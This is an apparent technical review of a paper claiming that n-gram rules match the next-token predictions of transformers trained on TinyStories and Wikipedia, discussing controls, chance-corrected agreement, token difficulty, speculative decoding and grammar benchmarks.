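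| Run the search on the actual next tokens of human text | Whether the search fits models better than it fits any text | No |
| Run the search on shuffled predictions | How often the search succeeds by chance | No |

Nguyen comes closest to the second control in a separate experiment with five training runs of the TinyStories model, which differ only in the order of the training data. For each of about 6,000 seven-token contexts, Nguyen chose the suffix rule with the smallest average distance from all five models. A rule chosen this way can't score well just by matching the quirks of one run. But Nguyen chose and scored the rule on the same five runs, so there was no separate test. The contexts also came from the training data, where long patterns are certain to have a match. The experiment measured only distance, and the 79% and 68% figures come from rules fitted to a single model.

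Even a clean version of this control would have a limited effect. Two runs of the same model make similar predictions, so choosing a rule using one run's output is much like choosing it using the other's. The control would remove the part of the score that comes from fitting random differences between runs, but it would not make the optimal rule a way to predict the model's output in advance.

It would be more revealing to run the search on actual text, treating the next token as a one-hot distribution and picking the rule that gives this token the highest probability. If the rules matched Wikipedia's human writers nearly as often as they match the Wikipedia model, then the search would produce high agreement with any sensible text, and that agreement would be little evidence of how models work. The test has to use Wikipedia because GPT-4 wrote TinyStories.

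Nguyen reports how often the optimal rule's top choice matches the actual text, but that rule was selected to fit the model's prediction. The control would need a rule selected to fit the text instead. Because a model's top choice is always a token with a high probability under the model, whereas a human writer sometimes picks an unlikely word, it would be fairer to sample a token from the model's distribution, run the search on that token, and compare the result with the search on the human writer's token.

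The shuffled control would pair each context with the model's prediction for some other context. Any agreement would then come from chance and common tokens such as commas and "the". A stricter version would swap predictions only between contexts that end in the same token, to preserve the effect of the last word. If the full ruleset gained much more than the suffix rules under shuffling, this would suggest that part of the 12.4 points from dropped tokens and wildcards also comes from selection.

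### Choosing the rule in advance

The most direct test is to choose the rule before the model makes its prediction. Several published systems show that this is possible, although none uses Nguyen's rules.

Blending the rules with weights fixed in advance avoids the need to choose one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can blend rules this way for sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols. The transformer finds earlier places in the sequence that resemble the current context, gives more weight to those that match more of it, and combines what came next in each. The result is close to a classical method for smoothing n-gram models.

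The weights can also depend on the context. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) had models continue text in artificial languages, with n-gram counts taken from the prompt. A large transformer's predictions were closer to those of a simple 3-gram model (average variational distance 0.21) than to the true distribution of the language (0.36). A small neural network that received only n-gram statistics and learned how to weight them came closer to the transformer than the 3-gram model did. This is good evidence that n-gram counts can closely describe a transformer's predictions without choosing rules after seeing its answers, but only for artificial languages, which are much simpler than English.

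In *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) built a predictor for ordinary text that searches its input for sequences similar to the current one, using both exact n-gram matches and a learned measure of similarity. It improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models and narrowed the gap with large language models. But a system can get better at predicting text without becoming a better description of any particular model. In *What Comes Next and Why*, Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026) present a similar system for sequences of events such as purchases, in which the history alone determines whether a rule applies.

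Speculative decoding, an engineering technique, provides direct measurements of agreement with a language model. A fast predictor drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the part it accepts, which is faster than generating one token at a time. Because the draft has to come first, the rule that produces it can't be chosen after seeing the model's answer.

The acceptance rates correspond to Nguyen's two measures. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains that a model that always picks its most likely token accepts a drafted token only if the drafter's top choice matches its own. If the model samples from its distribution, it accepts with probability 1 minus the variational distance. By this formula, the TinyStories model would accept about 53% of single tokens drafted by backoff and about 73% from a drafter that somehow always knew the optimal rule.

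van den Bosch (2026), in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, tested n-gram drafters on the language model Mistral-7B. The simplest good one looks for the most recent place where the last one to three tokens occurred, in the prompt or in the text generated so far, and copies what followed. The model accepted 56% of its proposed tokens on general text and 36% on legal text. On about 30% of its attempts the drafter found no usable match and proposed nothing.

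Another drafter has a gate that blocks a proposal if the match is short or if different tokens followed the matched text on different occasions. The gate raised acceptance from 55% to 76% on general text and from 36% to 61% on legal text, but it left the drafter with no proposal on more than half of its attempts. So the context alone can help predict when an n-gram will match the model.

These percentages are not comparable with 79% and 68%, because the drafters skip hard cases and a model accepts a token only if it has accepted all the earlier ones in the same draft. Much of the drafters' success also comes from the model repeating itself. In the legal texts, the share of positions where the last four tokens had already occurred in the output rose from 7% in the first hundred tokens to 81% in the last hundred.

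In *Hybrid Spark*, Ranjan and Venkitesh (2026) estimated in advance how likely the model is to accept each n-gram proposal from the length of the match, whether the next-best match continues in the same way, and how far back the repetition extends. They fitted the estimate on 764 prompts and kept 766 others for testing. With a match of at least five tokens, the model accepted the first proposed token 76% of the time on general text and 88% on code editing.

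In the same paper, Ranjan and Venkitesh cite an experiment in which an oracle, a procedure that knows the outcome, picked the better of two drafters at every step and beat both. They treat this as a reason to look for a usable method of choosing, and they measure their own method separately. In these terms, Nguyen's 78% is an oracle's score, and the 56.7% is the score of one simple usable method.

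The same could be done for Nguyen's rules, since the training text and n-gram counts are public. A selector could be trained on some of the stories to predict which of the 610 rules will be closest to the model's prediction in a given context, then choose rules for the remaining stories. Its agreement with the model on those stories would show how much of the 21-point gap between backoff and the optimal rule can be closed using only the context. The selector would have to be simple, because a large neural network could predict the next token itself and pick any rule that gave the same token. A high score would then no longer be evidence about n-gram rules.

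## Separating easy tokens from hard ones

Even a rule fixed in advance can agree with a model merely because the text leaves little choice about the next token. The story about Roxy the rhinoceros, for example, begins "Once upon a time". By Nguyen's counts, 67% of the about 2.12 million stories in the training data begin with "Once". The next token is "upon" in 88% of those, and after "Once upon" it is "a" in 99.9% of cases. A counting rule and a transformer will both have "a" as their top choice here, as would almost any other predictor. Easy tokens are those, like this "a", that the nearby context almost determines.

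### How accuracy forces agreement

Each token in a text has only one right answer, so two predictors that are usually right must often agree. Suppose the model's accuracy is m and the rule's is r. The model is wrong on a share 1 − m of the tokens, and the rule on a share 1 − r. Even if they are never wrong on the same token, their errors cover only (1 − m) + (1 − r) of the text. Both are right on all the other tokens, so they agree on at least

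1 − (1 − m) − (1 − r) = m + r − 1

of them. There is also a maximum. If one predictor is more accurate than the other, they must disagree on at least the difference between their accuracies.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. This higher agreement doesn't make the 75% model a better copy of the 95% model, since none of the models was trained to copy another.

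The TinyStories model has an accuracy of 69.6%, so a rule that was right 60% of the time would have to agree with it on at least 29.6% of tokens. On Wikipedia, where the model's accuracy is 54.9%, a rule that was right half the time would have to agree with it on at least 4.9%. These minimums are far below the observed agreement of 79% and 68%. But agreement would be that low only if the two predictors' errors overlapped as little as possible, which is unlikely because a token that is hard for one predictor is often hard for another.

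### Correcting for chance

A more realistic baseline is the agreement we would expect if the two predictors' errors were unrelated. The usual correction is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used it to compare people with image-recognition networks, counting an agreement whenever both were right or both were wrong. If two observers have accuracies m and r and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is mr + (1 − m)(1 − r). For two observers with 90% accuracy, that is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91% of images, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

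Geirhos and colleagues call this score error consistency, and it can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average score of 0.331. A standard network scored 0.068 with people, but 0.711 with a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people are with each other.

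The formula needs adapting for language models because there are thousands of possible tokens. Suppose the story has "climb", the model predicts "play" and the rule predicts "the". Error consistency would count this as agreement because both predictions are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this for multiple-choice questions by counting different wrong answers as disagreement. They calculate chance agreement by assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With the 32,678 tokens in Nguyen's vocabulary, the chance of matching on a wrong token would then be almost zero. For questions with no fixed list of answers, Goel and colleagues therefore recommend using just m × r as the expected agreement.

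That is probably too low for ordinary text, where wrong predictions cluster on a few plausible words. After "Roxy loved to", a predictor that misses "climb" is much more likely to predict "play" than a random token. The true chance level should be between mr, if two wrong predictions never match, and mr + (1 − m)(1 − r), if they always do.

The range is wide, as the backoff rule shows. It agrees with the TinyStories model on 56.7% of tokens, but Nguyen doesn't report how often the rule correctly predicts the story's next token, so the table uses three assumed accuracies.

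| Assumed accuracy of backoff | Expected agreement if wrong predictions never match | Corrected score | Expected agreement if they always match | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 31.3% | 0.37 | 48.0% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 34.8% | 0.34 | 50.0% | 0.13 |
| 55% | 38.3% | 0.30 | 52.0% | 0.10 |

Backoff agrees with the model more often than expected by chance in every row, but the corrected score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.37. The same calculation would be misleading for the 78% and 79% figures because it assumes that the two predictors work independently, and Nguyen's search picks the rule that best fits the model.

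Goel and colleagues also replace top choices with probabilities. Their measure of observed agreement, for each question, is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own distribution:

sum over all options of (model 1's probability × model 2's probability)

This measure avoids treating probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 as completely different from 0.51 and 0.49. But on open-ended text, even an exact copy of a model can score low. If the model divides its probability evenly among ten tokens, the copy would score only 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A good model can be sure of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a story often has several good continuations, so scores on stories would need to be compared with the score of an exact copy.

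### Why one chance correction for the whole text is not enough

All these formulas treat every token as equally difficult. Suppose half the tokens are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated predictors are each right on 95% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half. Each predictor's overall accuracy is 67.5%, so the m × r formula gives an expected agreement of 45.6%. But the chance that both are right is 0.95² on the easy half and 0.40² on the hard half, which averages to 53.1%.

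Even if their wrong predictions never match, these predictors would have a corrected score of about 0.14, only because the same tokens are easy for both. Removing this effect requires correcting the score separately for groups of tokens of similar difficulty.

### Comparing with an independent model

Stanton and colleagues use a control experiment instead of a formula. They study distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To test whether a student has copied its teacher, they train a second student in the same way but from an independently trained teacher. If both students agree with the original teacher equally often, the agreement comes from being good at the task and is not evidence of copying.

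The control students often did nearly as well as the real ones. In one of the experiments without a control, student and teacher had the same design and sorted images into 100 categories. The teacher was right on 70.5% of test images, and the student agreed with it on 77.2%. Those numbers are close to the TinyStories model's 69.6% accuracy and 78% agreement with the rules, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A successful copy also reproduces its teacher's mistakes. In an easier experiment on handwritten digits, a student with enough examples agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of images, even though the teacher was right on only about 85%.

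A similar control is possible for n-gram rules. One could split TinyStories in half, train the model on one half, and count n-grams separately in each. If predictions from the unseen half's counts matched the model's almost as often as predictions from the training half's counts, the agreement would mostly reflect what children's stories have in common, and would provide little evidence about how the model uses the particular text it learned from.

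Knowing how often two training runs of the same model have the same top choice would also help. If they agreed on 80% of tokens, the rules' 78% would be close to the best possible for any description that wasn't fitted to a single run. If they agreed on 95%, the rules would be missing a lot. Nguyen trained the same model five times but reports the distances between the runs' predictions, not how often their top choices match.

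### Predictions that stay the same between training runs

Those distances provide the best evidence in Nguyen's paper about which predictions the rules fit. Nguyen took roughly 6,000 seven-token contexts from every frequency range and, for each context, compared the average variational distance between pairs of models with the average distance from the models to the best-fitting suffix rule.

When the five models made similar predictions, at least one n-gram rule usually gave a prediction close to all of theirs. Nguyen found almost the same pattern on Wikipedia, using about 6,800 six-token contexts.

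Part of this pattern is unavoidable. If predictions from different runs are 0.4 apart on average, any single rule must be at least 0.2 from them on average, so the rules were bound to fit badly where the runs varied a lot. The rules also usually fit well where the runs varied little, which is informative because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

Frequency is a weaker guide. Model predictions are usually close to the full seven-token rule when the context is very common in the training data. Among contexts that occur only once, some predictions are close to it, while others are at a distance near the maximum of 1. The differences between training runs also vary widely for contexts with low or intermediate counts. Some of the poor fits disappear when shorter suffix rules are allowed, which suggests that the models often predict from only part of a rare context.

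A token can be hard to predict even when its prediction is stable across models. For example, five models might all give similar probabilities to the same twenty verbs after "She". Predictions may be stable because the text leaves little choice or because all five models have learned the same n-gram statistics, and Nguyen's experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) shows which kinds of token get similar predictions from models trained with different random seeds. The researchers used five training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared the runs' predictions for 4,662 tokens of text. They measured the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

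Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than for rare tokens and content words, such as nouns. For rare tokens, the runs' predictions ended up further apart than before training, when all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. In a regression that controlled for part of speech and model size, each one-unit increase in log frequency was associated with a divergence about 0.05 lower from early in training onward.

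Individual tokens varied far more than that. The divergence was 0.013 for the word ending "ptions", 0.060 for "'t" and 0.066 for "am", but about 0.41 for "known" and "visual", and 2.87 for "LEY". Word endings are often easy because the beginning of the word limits what can follow. In the Roxy story, the TinyStories model correctly predicts the last three pieces of "rhinoceros" once it has "rh". But "LEY" and several other tokens with high divergence are also pieces of words, so not all word pieces are easy.

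Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped the tokens by the probability that the fully trained model assigned them. The runs converged strongly on tokens that were almost certain under the model. Among tokens with a probability of 1/2 or less, convergence varied little, even down to probabilities below 1/200. This suggests a fairly sharp divide between very predictable tokens and the rest.

Together, the two studies suggest that n-gram rules match models best on frequent tokens and function words. That is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from different models and kinds of text, and Fehlauer and colleagues didn't compare their models with n-gram rules.

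### How uncertainty is distributed

Researchers often measure a token's difficulty by the entropy of a model's prediction:

entropy = − sum over all tokens of (probability × log₂ probability)

Entropy is 0 bits if the model gives one token all the probability, 1 bit if it divides the probability evenly between two tokens, and about 3.3 bits if it divides it evenly among ten.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how entropy is distributed in ordinary web text, using a model with about a billion parameters. As the model received more context, up to thousands of tokens, a growing share of its predictions had near-zero entropy. Uncertainty on the remaining tokens also fell, but slowly, and the two changes contributed about equally to the drop in average entropy.

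Scheibner and colleagues saw no sign that local rules of spelling or grammar produced near-certain predictions when the context was short. Many of the tokens that a model predicts easily may therefore depend on context that a seven-token rule can't use, which complicates the idea that easy tokens explain the agreement with n-gram rules. However, the result may partly reflect a weakness of the models, since they are trained mostly on long contexts and the four models in the study differed considerably on short ones. Children's stories with stock openings may also contain more locally predictable tokens than web text does.

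*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) examines how token difficulty affects disagreement between training runs. It groups tokens by their entropy under one fixed model, so each group contains the same tokens throughout. Larger models disagreed less from run to run, but the disagreement shrank more slowly on high-entropy tokens. Hard tokens therefore account for a rising share of the remaining disagreement as models grow.

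Entropy is also very uneven in the reasoning that models write out before giving an answer. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined a million tokens of such reasoning and found that most had low entropy. It calls the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because they are often where the reasoning could go in different directions. Its main result is that these tokens drive the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

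If something similar holds elsewhere, a rule could match a model on most tokens and still miss most of the choices that steer its reasoning. Low-entropy tokens can also involve reasoning. After "17 × 23 =", a model that can multiply may be almost certain of "391" because it has worked out the answer. An n-gram rule could get it right only if the training data contained a helpful match. Children's stories and encyclopedia articles also contain much less calculation of this kind, so results about written-out reasoning may not carry over to them.

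### How 79% could hide low agreement on hard tokens

An overall agreement figure is an average over easy and hard tokens, weighted by how common each kind is. If 60% of the tokens are easy, and the rule and model agree on 97% of those and 52% of the rest, the overall figure is

0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 52% = 58.2% + 20.8% = 79%

Very different combinations give the same total. All the numbers in this table are invented.

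| Share of easy tokens | Agreement on easy tokens | Agreement on hard tokens | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 60% | 90% | 62.5% | 79% |
| 60% | 97% | 52% | 79% |
| 80% | 97% | 7% | 79% |

The rule describes the model equally well on easy and hard tokens in the top row, but fails almost completely on hard tokens in the bottom row. The overall agreement figure does not show this failure.

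The proportion of easy tokens could also explain differences in agreement between datasets. With 97% agreement on easy tokens and 52% on hard ones, a text with 36% easy tokens would have an overall agreement of 68%, the same as Nguyen's figure for Wikipedia. Agreement could therefore drop from 79% to 68% even if the rules described the model equally well on tokens of a given difficulty in both datasets.

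Nguyen's paper doesn't break down the agreement by token difficulty. The evidence from repeated training runs makes it plausible that the matches are concentrated on easy tokens, but this is an inference.

A researcher could test the inference by sorting the test tokens by difficulty and repeating the comparison with the rule data that Google DeepMind has released. The measure of difficulty should come from a separately trained model. Using the entropy of the model under study would favour the rules, because even a poorly fitting rule can match the model's top choice when its prediction is confident.

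The researcher could measure agreement within each group for backoff and the optimal rule, and compare both with the agreement between two training runs. The researcher could also sort the tokens again using a model that sees only the last seven tokens. Agreement on tokens that are easy with the full context but hard with seven tokens would show whether the rules still match the model's predictions when the useful information lies further back.

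If backoff's agreement on hard tokens were close to the chance level for those tokens, most of its 56.7% agreement would come from the text being easy. If it stayed well above chance and close to the agreement between training runs, easy tokens could not fully explain the result. For the optimal rule, the chance level would also have to account for the search among candidate rules, which may help most on hard tokens, where the candidates' top choices are likely to vary more.

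## Sorting the disagreements

With seven tokens of context, the optimal rule and the model have different top predictions on 21 or 22% of tokens in TinyStories and 32 to 35% in Wikipedia, depending on the distance measure. These disagreements may reflect an ability that the rules lack, but they can also come from a near-tie between two good words, an easily filled gap in the ruleset, or a mistake by the model.

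Nguyen annotated a few passages token by token, and the story about Roxy the rhinoceros contains several kinds of disagreement. Roxy loves to climb, and one day she finds an icy hill. The excerpt has 55 predicted tokens, and the model and the closest rule in the full ruleset disagree on seven. ("R" and "oxy" are the two tokens of "Roxy".)

| Text just before | Story | Model | Rule | Which is right |
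|---|---|---|---|---|
| lived a rhinoceros | named | named | full stop | model |
| loved to climb. | She | One | Every | neither |
| loved to climb. She | climbed | would | climbed | rule |
| rocks, and hills. | One | One | Still | model |
| and hills. One day, | R | R | she | model |
| hills. One day, R | oxy | oxy | over | model |
| day, Roxy found an | icy | unusual | old | neither |

### Setting aside near ties

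The model and the rule can disagree where many words would fit, such as at the start of a sentence. After "Roxy loved to climb.", the model's top choice is "One", the rule's is "Every", and the story has "She". If the model gives several tokens almost the same probability, its top choice may depend on chance differences in training, and a model from another training run might well have the rule's token as its top choice. Such a disagreement is weak evidence of what the model can do.

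The first step is therefore to compare the model with a second training run and set aside every token on which the two runs have different top choices. This must include tokens on which the rule and the model agreed, because near ties also produce agreements by chance. Suppose the rule and the model agree on 78 of 100 tokens and disagree on 22, and the runs differ on 10 of the agreements and 8 of the disagreements. Setting aside all 18 leaves 14 disagreements among 82 tokens, or 17%. Setting aside only the 8 unstable disagreements would leave 14 among 92, or 15%, which would overstate how well the rules match the model.

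Nguyen suggests treating predictions that vary a lot between runs as noise, but some of them may not be. Two runs will also make different predictions if only one has learned to keep track of a character's name. It would be safer to call a token a near tie only if the model's two highest probabilities are also close together.

Nguyen's annotations don't include those probabilities, but "She" and "icy" look like near ties, since many words would fit in either place. "Climbed" may be another, because "She would climb" is also a natural continuation.

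### Looking for a richer rule

The next question is whether a slightly better set of rules would have matched the model, and Roxy's name is a good test. At its second mention, in "Roxy loved to climb", the first mention is still within the last seven tokens, and the rules reproduce both halves of the name. At the third mention, the previous "Roxy" is 17 tokens back. The model predicts both halves correctly, but the closest rule for the second half now matches "day R", and its top prediction is "over", presumably because some training stories are about a dog called Rover.

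Counting n-grams in the story itself, as well as in the training data, would correct the prediction of "oxy", because "oxy" followed the previous "R" in the story. N-gram drafters for speculative decoding use this method. It wouldn't work for "R", because "One day," hasn't occurred earlier in the story. A rule for "R" would have to be something like "after 'One day,' comes the main character's name", and it would need a way to identify that name.

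Shortening the model's context can show whether its prediction depends on earlier text. Nguyen did this in an experiment on overfitting, giving the model only the last few tokens. For each disagreement, one could give the model only the seven tokens the rules use. Given just "and hills. One day, R", the model would lack the earlier text that identifies the character as Roxy. If the model's top choice stays the same with seven tokens, the disagreement must come from how it uses those tokens.

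The model may treat a word as a member of a class. "Lived a rhinoceros" occurs only 41 times in the training data, and "rhinoceros" takes up four of the seven tokens a rule can use. A rule that accepted any animal in place of "rhinoceros" would have far more examples, and would probably predict "named", as the model does. Nguyen speculates that language models may apply rules of this kind, which use statistics about categories of words instead of individual tokens, but expects the right set of rules to be hard to find.

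Wildcards already resolve some disagreements between the rules and the model. After "One day, Roxy", the closest suffix rule has 17 matches, and its top choice is "was". The full ruleset includes a pattern that accepts any ending after "R", so it also matches stories about other characters. That pattern has 390 matches, and its top choice is "saw", the same as the model's.

Over the whole excerpt, the suffix rules disagree with the model 13 times, the rules with dropped tokens 12 times, and the full ruleset 7 times. The full ruleset removes three of the six disagreements through patterns with 33, 73 and 390 matches. It removes the other three through patterns with one, two and five matches, so those agreements may be due to chance. Adding more rules would carry the same risk unless the rule is chosen in advance.

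The disagreements that remain after both steps may require computation over the context. In an invented story where Roxy has five berries and eats two, a model that predicts "three" after "Now she had" may have done the subtraction. The best candidate in the real excerpt is "One", because "One day" often ends the introduction of a children's story and the model may be responding to how far the story has progressed. But it may instead have learned that "One" is common after a full stop near the beginning of a text. Failing to find a matching rule doesn't prove that the model does this kind of computation, and we would have to test its internal mechanism to find out.

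### Disagreements on Wikipedia

In one of Nguyen's two Wikipedia passages, a list of the swallows of Guyana, the model and the rule disagree on seven tokens, and both are wrong every time. After "Blue-", for example, the model's top choice is "headed" and the rule's is "w", perhaps the start of "winged". The text has "and", because the bird is the blue-and-white swallow. Most of the seven tokens depend on facts that the preceding text doesn't give, such as which country the article is about.

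The other passage is about a music video. After "Keith tells the", the model correctly predicts "audience", while the rule's top choice is a full stop. The rule's pattern is "of suggestive" followed by any four tokens, so it ignores the words "Keith tells the". A few words later, after "shooting the", the model correctly predicts "video" and the rule doesn't. "Video" last occurred 17 tokens earlier, too far back for the rule to use.

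### Which side is right

In the Roxy excerpt, the model and the rule disagree seven times. Only the model is right in four of these cases, only the rule is right in one, and neither is right in two. The case where only the rule is right is "She climbed", where the rule is based on 114 matches in the training data. Disagreeing with the rule therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has ability, so a researcher has to record which side is right each time.

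Overall accuracy gives only part of the answer. Whenever just one of the two is right, they disagree, so

share where only the model is right − share where only the rule is right = model's accuracy − rule's accuracy

If the optimal rule were 62% accurate, it would be 7.6 points less accurate than the TinyStories model, which is 69.6% accurate. The 22 points of disagreement might then consist of 8 points where only the model is right, 0.4 where only the rule is right, and 13.6 where neither is. They might also split into 14, 6.4 and 1.6 points. When the two disagree, the rule is almost never right in the first case but often right in the second.

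Liu and colleagues found some evidence that counting can succeed where a much larger model fails. They looked at tokens in human-written text to which the Llama-2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, gave a very low probability. The longest-match rule predicted more than 20% of these tokens correctly, and about 50% of those where the matching text in the training data always continued the same way. Nguyen's rules might do less well because they have a seven-token limit, which the longest-match rule does not.

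### Grammar tests with an n-gram baseline

Ordinary text contains few tokens that clearly separate a good model from a counting rule, so researchers have built tests in which nearby words are not enough to choose the right answer. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A language model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

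The baseline was a 5-gram model with counts from 3.1 billion tokens. The table compares its scores with those of individual people and GPT-2, a transformer from 2019.

| Type of pair | Ungrammatical example | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
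| Irregular verb forms | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Word order in questions | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

The 5-gram model comes closest to GPT-2 on irregular verb forms, where the neighbouring words often indicate the correct form. It does worse than guessing on reflexive pronouns, which GPT-2 gets almost entirely right.

The 5-gram model's score drops by 35 points on average when an adjective separates "that" from its noun, as in "that nice man" against "that nice men", while the neural models lose three to five. Nguyen's full ruleset would probably lose less than the 5-gram model, because a wildcard can skip the adjective. Nearby words can also cause transformers to make errors. GPT-2 scored 22 points lower on subject-verb agreement when another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake".

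BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for their limited structural variety and often implausible meanings. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee equal skill with natural sentences. One advantage of the implausibility is that the exact wording is unlikely to be in the training data.

Newer models generally do well on similar tests in other languages, although those scores aren't directly comparable with the English ones. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports results on MultiBLiMP, a multilingual collection of such pairs. Llama 70B scored 97.7% in Dutch and 91.0% in Icelandic, and Gemma 27B scored 97.6% and 96.0%. Both did somewhat worse on BLiMPPI's own pairs, which test words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. Llama scored 94.9% on the Dutch pairs and 85.1% on the Icelandic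 ones, though there are only 47 Icelandic pairs.

A model's results can still be uneven across types of minimal pair. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French, Qwen2.5-14b scored at least 84% on 17 of 20 types but only 33% on one. Faulty pairs may explain some low scores, since *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that the judgments that come with QFrBLiMP have low reliability.

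### Words that need the whole passage

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, tested whether models can use a longer context. They took passages of about 75 tokens from unpublished novels and asked models to predict the last word. They first discarded every passage whose last word was fairly predictable for any of four simple language models. They then kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the last word from the whole passage and nobody guessed it in ten attempts from the last sentence alone.

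In one passage, the narrator is enjoying toast, fruit and cold water under a tree, which almost makes up for the lack of "coffee", the missing word. The passage hasn't mentioned coffee, so the reader has to infer it from the description of a breakfast. But more than 80% of the passages already contain the missing word, as with Roxy's name, and nearly half of the missing words are names.

In the original experiments, an n-gram model was right on 0.1% of LAMBADA passages and on 19.1% of unfiltered passages from the same novels. The low score is partly by design, because one of the four models Paperno and colleagues used to discard passages was an n-gram model. The neural networks they tested did no better on LAMBADA, but these were older designs than the transformer, so their failure is not evidence about current models.

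Paperno and colleagues also tried an n-gram model with a cache, which gives extra probability to words that have already occurred in the passage. It was still right only 0.1% of the time, but the median rank of the correct word improved from 993rd to 87th. Counting words within the passage helps a lot, but it isn't enough to identify which earlier word is needed.

Only about one in 25 of the passages that people saw passed every stage, so words that readers can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence are probably rare in fiction. A model could learn to predict all of them while barely changing a figure like 79%.

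### What 79% means for a whole sentence

Even when disagreements are a fairly small share of predictions, most sentences contain at least one. If disagreements were independent, then at 79% agreement the rules and the model would have about a 0.9% chance (0.79²⁰) of agreeing on every token in a 20-token sentence. At Wikipedia's 68%, the chance would be about 0.04%. Nguyen's test stories average about 220 tokens, so a story of that length would contain about 46 disagreements.

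Real disagreements aren't independent, and the share of sentences that match throughout depends on how they cluster. Suppose that a fifth of all sentences are stock phrases with 99% agreement per token, and the rest have 74% agreement. The average is still 79%, but now about 17% of 20-token sentences match throughout, and nearly all of those are stock phrases. In the Roxy excerpt, two of the five sentences match throughout, and four of the seven disagreements are in the sentence where she finds the icy hill.

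### Predicting a text and writing one

In all these comparisons, the rule and the model predict each token from the real story text before it. For example, both wrongly predict "play" after "Roxy loved to", but their next prediction is based on "Roxy loved to climb", as the story has it. A wrong prediction never becomes part of the context, so it can't cause further mistakes.

When a model writes a story, each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next one. If a rule produced "over" after "One day, R", the story would be about Rover, and that would affect every later prediction. Two systems that agree on 79% of tokens in a given text could therefore write very different stories from the same opening.

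The optimal rule can't generate a story without the model. Backoff can, but its predictions would no longer depend on a character's name once the name was more than seven tokens back. It would also probably copy long stretches of its training data. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook shows this kind of copying in sentences generated from counts of Shakespeare's words. Sentences from single-word counts are incoherent, while those from 4-grams sound like Shakespeare partly because they repeat his text. For example, "It cannot be but so" is a line from *King John*.

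Liu and colleagues combined their longest-match rule with neural models. On given text, the rule improved even Llama-2 70B, whose perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the actual tokens) fell from 4.65 to 4.20. But in preliminary experiments with open-ended writing, the combination didn't seem to help and sometimes did harm. The rule occasionally predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic.

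## Checking whether agreement changes as models become more capable

If high agreement with n-gram rules were a sign of low competence, we would expect more capable models to agree with the rules less. Nguyen made a small comparison of agreement across models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each model made one pass through the training data, because the largest had shown signs of overfitting (learning the training text at the expense of predicting new text) after about four passes through TinyStories.

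### Better models with almost the same agreement

The table compares each model with the full ruleset, using up to seven tokens of context. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Dataset and model size | Loss | Accuracy | Agreement, L-infinity | Agreement, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 160M | 1.43 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| TinyStories, 420M | 1.28 | 65.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
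| TinyStories, 1.4B | 1.22 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Wikipedia, 160M | 2.63 | 50.0% | 67.8% | 63.8% |
| Wikipedia, 420M | 2.43 | 52.3% | 67.7% | 64.3% |
| Wikipedia, 1.4B | 2.26 | 54.9% | 67.7% | 65.0% |

On Wikipedia, the largest model is 4.9 points more accurate than the smallest, but their L-infinity agreement differs by only 0.1 points, too little to tell which model is better. Variational agreement rises slightly with model size, though we would expect it to fall if agreement were a sign of low competence.

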